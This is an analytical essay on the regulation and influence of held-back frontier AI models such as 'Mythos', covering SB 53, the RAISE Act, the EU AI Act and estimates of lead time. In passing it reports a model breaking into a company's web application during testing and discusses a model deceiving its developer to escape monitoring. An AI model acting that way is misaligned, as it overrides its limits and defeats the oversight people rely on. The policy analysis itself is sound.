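SB 53 does not let California stop a company from using a model. The company writes its own framework, the risk summaries are exempt from public records requests, and fines cannot exceed $1 million per violation. A company must publish a report on a model only when it makes the model available to others.

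SB 53's duty to report incidents is also narrow. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model count only if they result in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count without injuring anyone, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. When Anthropic's internal research model broke into a company's web application during a test, nobody was hurt, so SB 53 probably didn't require a report.

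Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's SB 53 closely, including on internal use. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Its main limit, like SB 53's, is that the state receives information about an unreleased model but doesn't approve its use. In December 2025 Trump signed an order aimed at curbing state regulation of AI, although the state laws cover internal use more directly than his order does.

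The EU's AI Act is stricter on models on the European market but weaker on models that never reach it. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold, which can be before training ends. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, including those that arise during development, and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

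Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet these duties. Signatories write a safety framework, evaluate models during development and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time they put it on the market.

These duties depend on the developer placing the model on the EU market. The act exempts research and testing before that point. Its preamble also excludes a model used purely for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI favour a plan in which a company keeps its best model internal permanently and sells products built on it. The exclusion might not cover this plan, because the EU could treat the model as being on the market if it is essential to those products.

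The table compares the rules for two kinds of held model from a large American developer.

| Rule | Only staff use the model | Selected partners also use it |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | The developer may volunteer the model | The government may get it up to 30 days before the partners |
| SB 53 | A published framework and confidential risk summaries | Also a public report on the model |
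| RAISE Act (from 2027) | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 |
| EU AI Act | Largely exempt if the use is purely internal | Applies if the developer supplies the model in the EU |

None of these rules requires a developer to get permission before its staff start using a model. OpenAI's own policy now requires an internal review first, but the company can change that policy at any time.

### What developers could disclose about internal use

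The laws that require developers to report on internal use give little detail about what the reports should contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes that developers disclose what the model can do, how staff use it, what safety measures apply and who makes decisions about it. The paper weighs the benefits and risks of disclosing each, and suggests using the list for public documents and confidential reports under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code.

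Anthropic already publishes something in each category, such as the share of research that Claude leads. But Anthropic chose what to publish, and a company with something to hide could leave it out. A fixed list of what to report would make omissions noticeable and let a regulator compare two companies that now report different things.

Disclosing information other than scores also carries risks. Details of how staff use a model could show rivals which parts of research are worth automating. A full description of the monitoring system would help an intruder, or a model that learned of it, avoid detection. Information about who can approve a model's use is probably the safest to publish, since it reveals little about how to build the model. It is also directly relevant to the fear that a few insiders could use an unreleased model to gain power.

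A developer could give a regulator the sensitive details and publish the rest, much as SB 53 combines a public framework with confidential summaries. The regulator would then need staff who can tell whether a summary is complete. A state emergency office would find that hard to judge because it has only what the company sends it.

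## Estimating how much influence belongs to the model itself

Many of the events that followed the Mythos announcement would probably have happened a little later anyway, once rivals had equally strong models. Crediting Mythos with everything that happened after 7 April therefore overstates its influence. Its own contribution is what happened before a rival would have had an equivalent model, plus anything that would not have happened even after a rival had one.

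### A simple estimate

As a formula, with lead time measured in months,

own contribution = (effect per month × lead time) + effects that outlast the lead.

Suppose a model has 100 units of effect a month, where a unit might be one repaired software flaw. Over a year, that adds up to 1,200 units. If a rival would have had an equivalent model after three months, only 300 of those units are due to the model itself. If the rival would have taken seven months, 700 are.

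A law can stay in force longer than the model's lead over its rival. Suppose the model also prompts a law that has 20 units of effect a month for five years, or 1,200 units in total. If the rival's model would have prompted the same law, the first model only brought it forward, which adds 60 units for a three-month lead and 140 for a seven-month lead. If nothing else would have led to the law, all 1,200 units count.

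| | Three-month lead | Seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| No law | 300 | 700 |
| A law that the rival's model would also have prompted | 360 | 840 |
| A law that nothing else would have prompted | 1,500 | 1,900 |

The lead time more than doubles the total in the first two rows but affects it much less in the last. For Mythos, whether the Treasury would have got its clearinghouse anyway may matter more than exactly how long OpenAI took to catch up.

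The formula assumes the rival would have used its model in the same way, which is doubtful. Anthropic gave Mythos to defenders first, but if a rival had immediately put an equivalent model on sale, attackers would have got it at the same time as defenders.

The lead time also depends on who is reacting. A rival model that sounds as dangerous is enough to alarm an official, but a thief keeps some advantage until anyone can download a model as good as the stolen one.

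### How far ahead Mythos was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, most of which test how well a model writes exploits for known flaws. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

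Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend, so a developer on the trend line would have reached its level around November 2026. That is different from a seven-month lead over OpenAI, which was already three months ahead of the trend. If OpenAI had kept that margin, it would have reached Mythos's level in August, about four months after GPT-5.5.

OpenAI may have caught up faster. On 23 June, 77 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI's specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. OpenAI had clearly caught up by 23 October, since *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives GPT-6 Astra 171 points on Epoch's cybersecurity index and Mythos Preview 165. Mythos Preview's lead over OpenAI's public models therefore lasted between about 2.5 and 6.5 months.

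In tests by Britain's AISI, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the hardest tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, The Decoder reported, and some people thought OpenAI had caught up at once. But according to Epoch AI, some early comparisons used a weaker version of Mythos, saved before Anthropic finished training it. The Glasswing partners had a much stronger one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. It also completed a second simulation that no model had finished before. With only ten attempts, the difference between six and three is weak evidence that Mythos was ahead, but the second result is stronger evidence.

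This correction may not have mattered to officials. If they believed in May that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos, they had the same reason for alarm whether or not it was true. Mythos could have been a few weeks ahead in causing alarm, even if it was several months ahead in writing exploits.

Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos was better at finding flaws. At 21 organisations, the number of serious recorded vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered the Glasswing partners up to $100 million in free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. In curl, a heavily checked code library, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The library's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

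Suppose partners repaired 100 flaws a month, and older models would have found 80 of them for the same money. Mythos's skill then accounts for only 20. But if nobody would have spent the money without Mythos, its influence also includes the other 80, because people's beliefs about it led to the spending.

### How long downloadable models took

Models that anyone can download put an upper limit on the lead, because nobody has an exclusive advantage once an equivalent is free to all. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry measured a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity in October. The best downloadable model at the time, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, had 160 points, five fewer than Mythos Preview.

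Anthropic's researchers thought the lead had already ended. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". The disagreement is partly about which skill to measure. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on the CyberGym benchmark, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which requires harder exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Epoch AI suspects that the best models have nearly reached the highest possible score on CyberGym, in which case the near tie there means little.

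Estimates for general ability are shorter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated a three-month lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December. The lag was 64 days when the developer published the model's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better model. In cybersecurity, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months this summer, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

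| Ability | When | Months behind the best public closed models | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 | Barry |
| General | January to May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| General | December 2026 | 3 | Raschka |

These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can deliberately or inadvertently prepare a model for questions they have seen.

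### Why the distance to held models is longer

All of these lags start from the day a company released a model publicly. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. In early December, Anthropic's best internal model was roughly three and a half months ahead of its best public one. If downloadable models take three months to match a public model, they need about six and a half months to match the internal one.

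This correction is much smaller when the rival also has unreleased models. OpenAI's unreleased model was a little over two months ahead of its public one, so comparing the two companies' internal models lengthens Anthropic's lead by only about a month. This estimate is rough because the OpenAI figure comes from pretraining loss and the Anthropic figure from benchmark scores.

The right starting date for the lead also depends on the type of influence. For internal use, the lead begins when staff get the model, which for Mythos was some time before the leak on 26 March. It begins later for effects that depend on what outsiders believe about the model, because they must first hear of it.

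### What remains after the lead ends

A column in Lawfare argues that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle", and that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has one. The battle may well be unwinnable, but a delay of a few months can still be valuable because defenders can use the time. Fasano and colleagues say that the Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had a comparable model.

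A repair keeps helping after the lead ends only if people install it. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 for each of six versions. An attacker with such a model can use the repair to find the flaw. Some of the 10,000 discoveries may therefore have helped attackers for a while, and the count overstates the lasting benefit.

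### Whether the influence belongs to the developer

Another objection is that the influence belongs to Anthropic, which has the staff, the chips and a record of building strong models. If somebody deleted Mythos, the company would build another model. It has already built several stronger ones, and *The Epoch Brief* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on Epoch's general index in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

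Other developers can also improve a model quickly. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2, using the same base model, and said that "every gain comes from post-training".

In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi writes that Mythos fit the trend after accounting for its greater size and the time that had passed. On that view, any developer with enough chips could have made something similar.

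The objection works well for deterrence. A rival that fears being permanently overtaken cares about what a company or country can build over the next few years, and deleting one finished model hardly changes that. The objection also works for investment, since investors backed Safe Superintelligence without knowing of any model it had made.

Even with nuclear weapons, the ability to build them may not be enough by itself to influence other governments, since Argentina's active nuclear programme worried them and Belgium's idle expertise did not. Like an active nuclear programme, a model can show outsiders what its developer is able to do, and Mythos probably did this for Anthropic. If Anthropic had never trained Mythos, officials would have learned the same thing later, from another model. Mythos's influence therefore includes how much sooner they learned it, even though deleting the model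 in June wouldn't have made anyone forget.

The objection fails for theft. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without the developer's staff or chips, and deleting the developer's own copy does not affect the stolen one.

It also fails for immediate use. If Anthropic had deleted Mythos the day before the model began its attack on HAWK, and had needed two months to rebuild it, the attack would have come two months later. Such a delay could matter a great deal in a two-week crisis.

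Accidents are a mixed case. They require a running model, since a company's talent and reputation alone can't cause a database break-in, but in the faulty security tests it often made little difference which model was running.

### Ranking the channels

Effects on a share price and effects on a law can't be measured in the same unit, so any ranking is partly a judgement. The table orders the channels by how much the model itself probably contributes beyond what would have happened without it.

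| Kind of model | Channels, largest first |
|---|---|
| Unknown and unused | Accidents in testing, theft |
| Unknown but used | Faster research, accidents, theft |
| Known but unused | Government policy, competitors, investors, deterrence |
| Known and used | Government policy, faster research, repairs by partners, investors, competitors, deterrence |
| Imagined | Investors, government policy, competitors, deterrence |

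For an unknown and unused model, accidents rank first because they have already happened. Theft's ranking is based on argument, though a theft could do far more damage than any accident so far. Suppose there is a 1% chance of theft each month, and a thief does 100 units of harm for each month of exclusive advantage. If the average theft happens halfway through the lead, the expected harm is about 4.5 units for a three-month lead and 24 for a seven-month lead. The longer lead gives thieves more time to succeed and a longer advantage when they do.

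Once staff use the model, its largest influence probably comes from speeding up research. A company that works 1.25 times as fast as its rivals gains a lead equal to 0.75 months of their work after three months and 1.75 months after seven, and it keeps some of that lead because the model helps to build its successor. There is good evidence that AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but how much of the speedup comes from models held before deployment is still disputed.

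For models that are known but unused, the order rests almost entirely on argument, because Model 1 was too ordinary to be a good test. GPT-2 provides some evidence that competitors react, though they probably react more to the published method than to the model.

Mythos Preview is the best-documented model that was both known and used. Policy comes first because officials reacted at once and the model probably shaped parts of the executive order. Investors rank lower because share prices fell only slightly and briefly after the leak. The order of research and repairs is a guess, and research could overtake policy if the gains from faster research keep compounding. Competitors and deterrence come last mainly because there is little evidence about them, and evidence would be hard to find even if the effects were large.

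A model that does not exist contributes nothing itself, so the formula applies to the belief that it exists, and the lead time becomes the time until people find out that it does not. Investors rank first by most likely effect because they react fastest and check least, as the March sell-off suggests, though a false rumour about a product might last only days. Governments can check by asking for a briefing or a demonstration, but they rank first by worst outcome, as the false belief about Iraq's weapons suggests.
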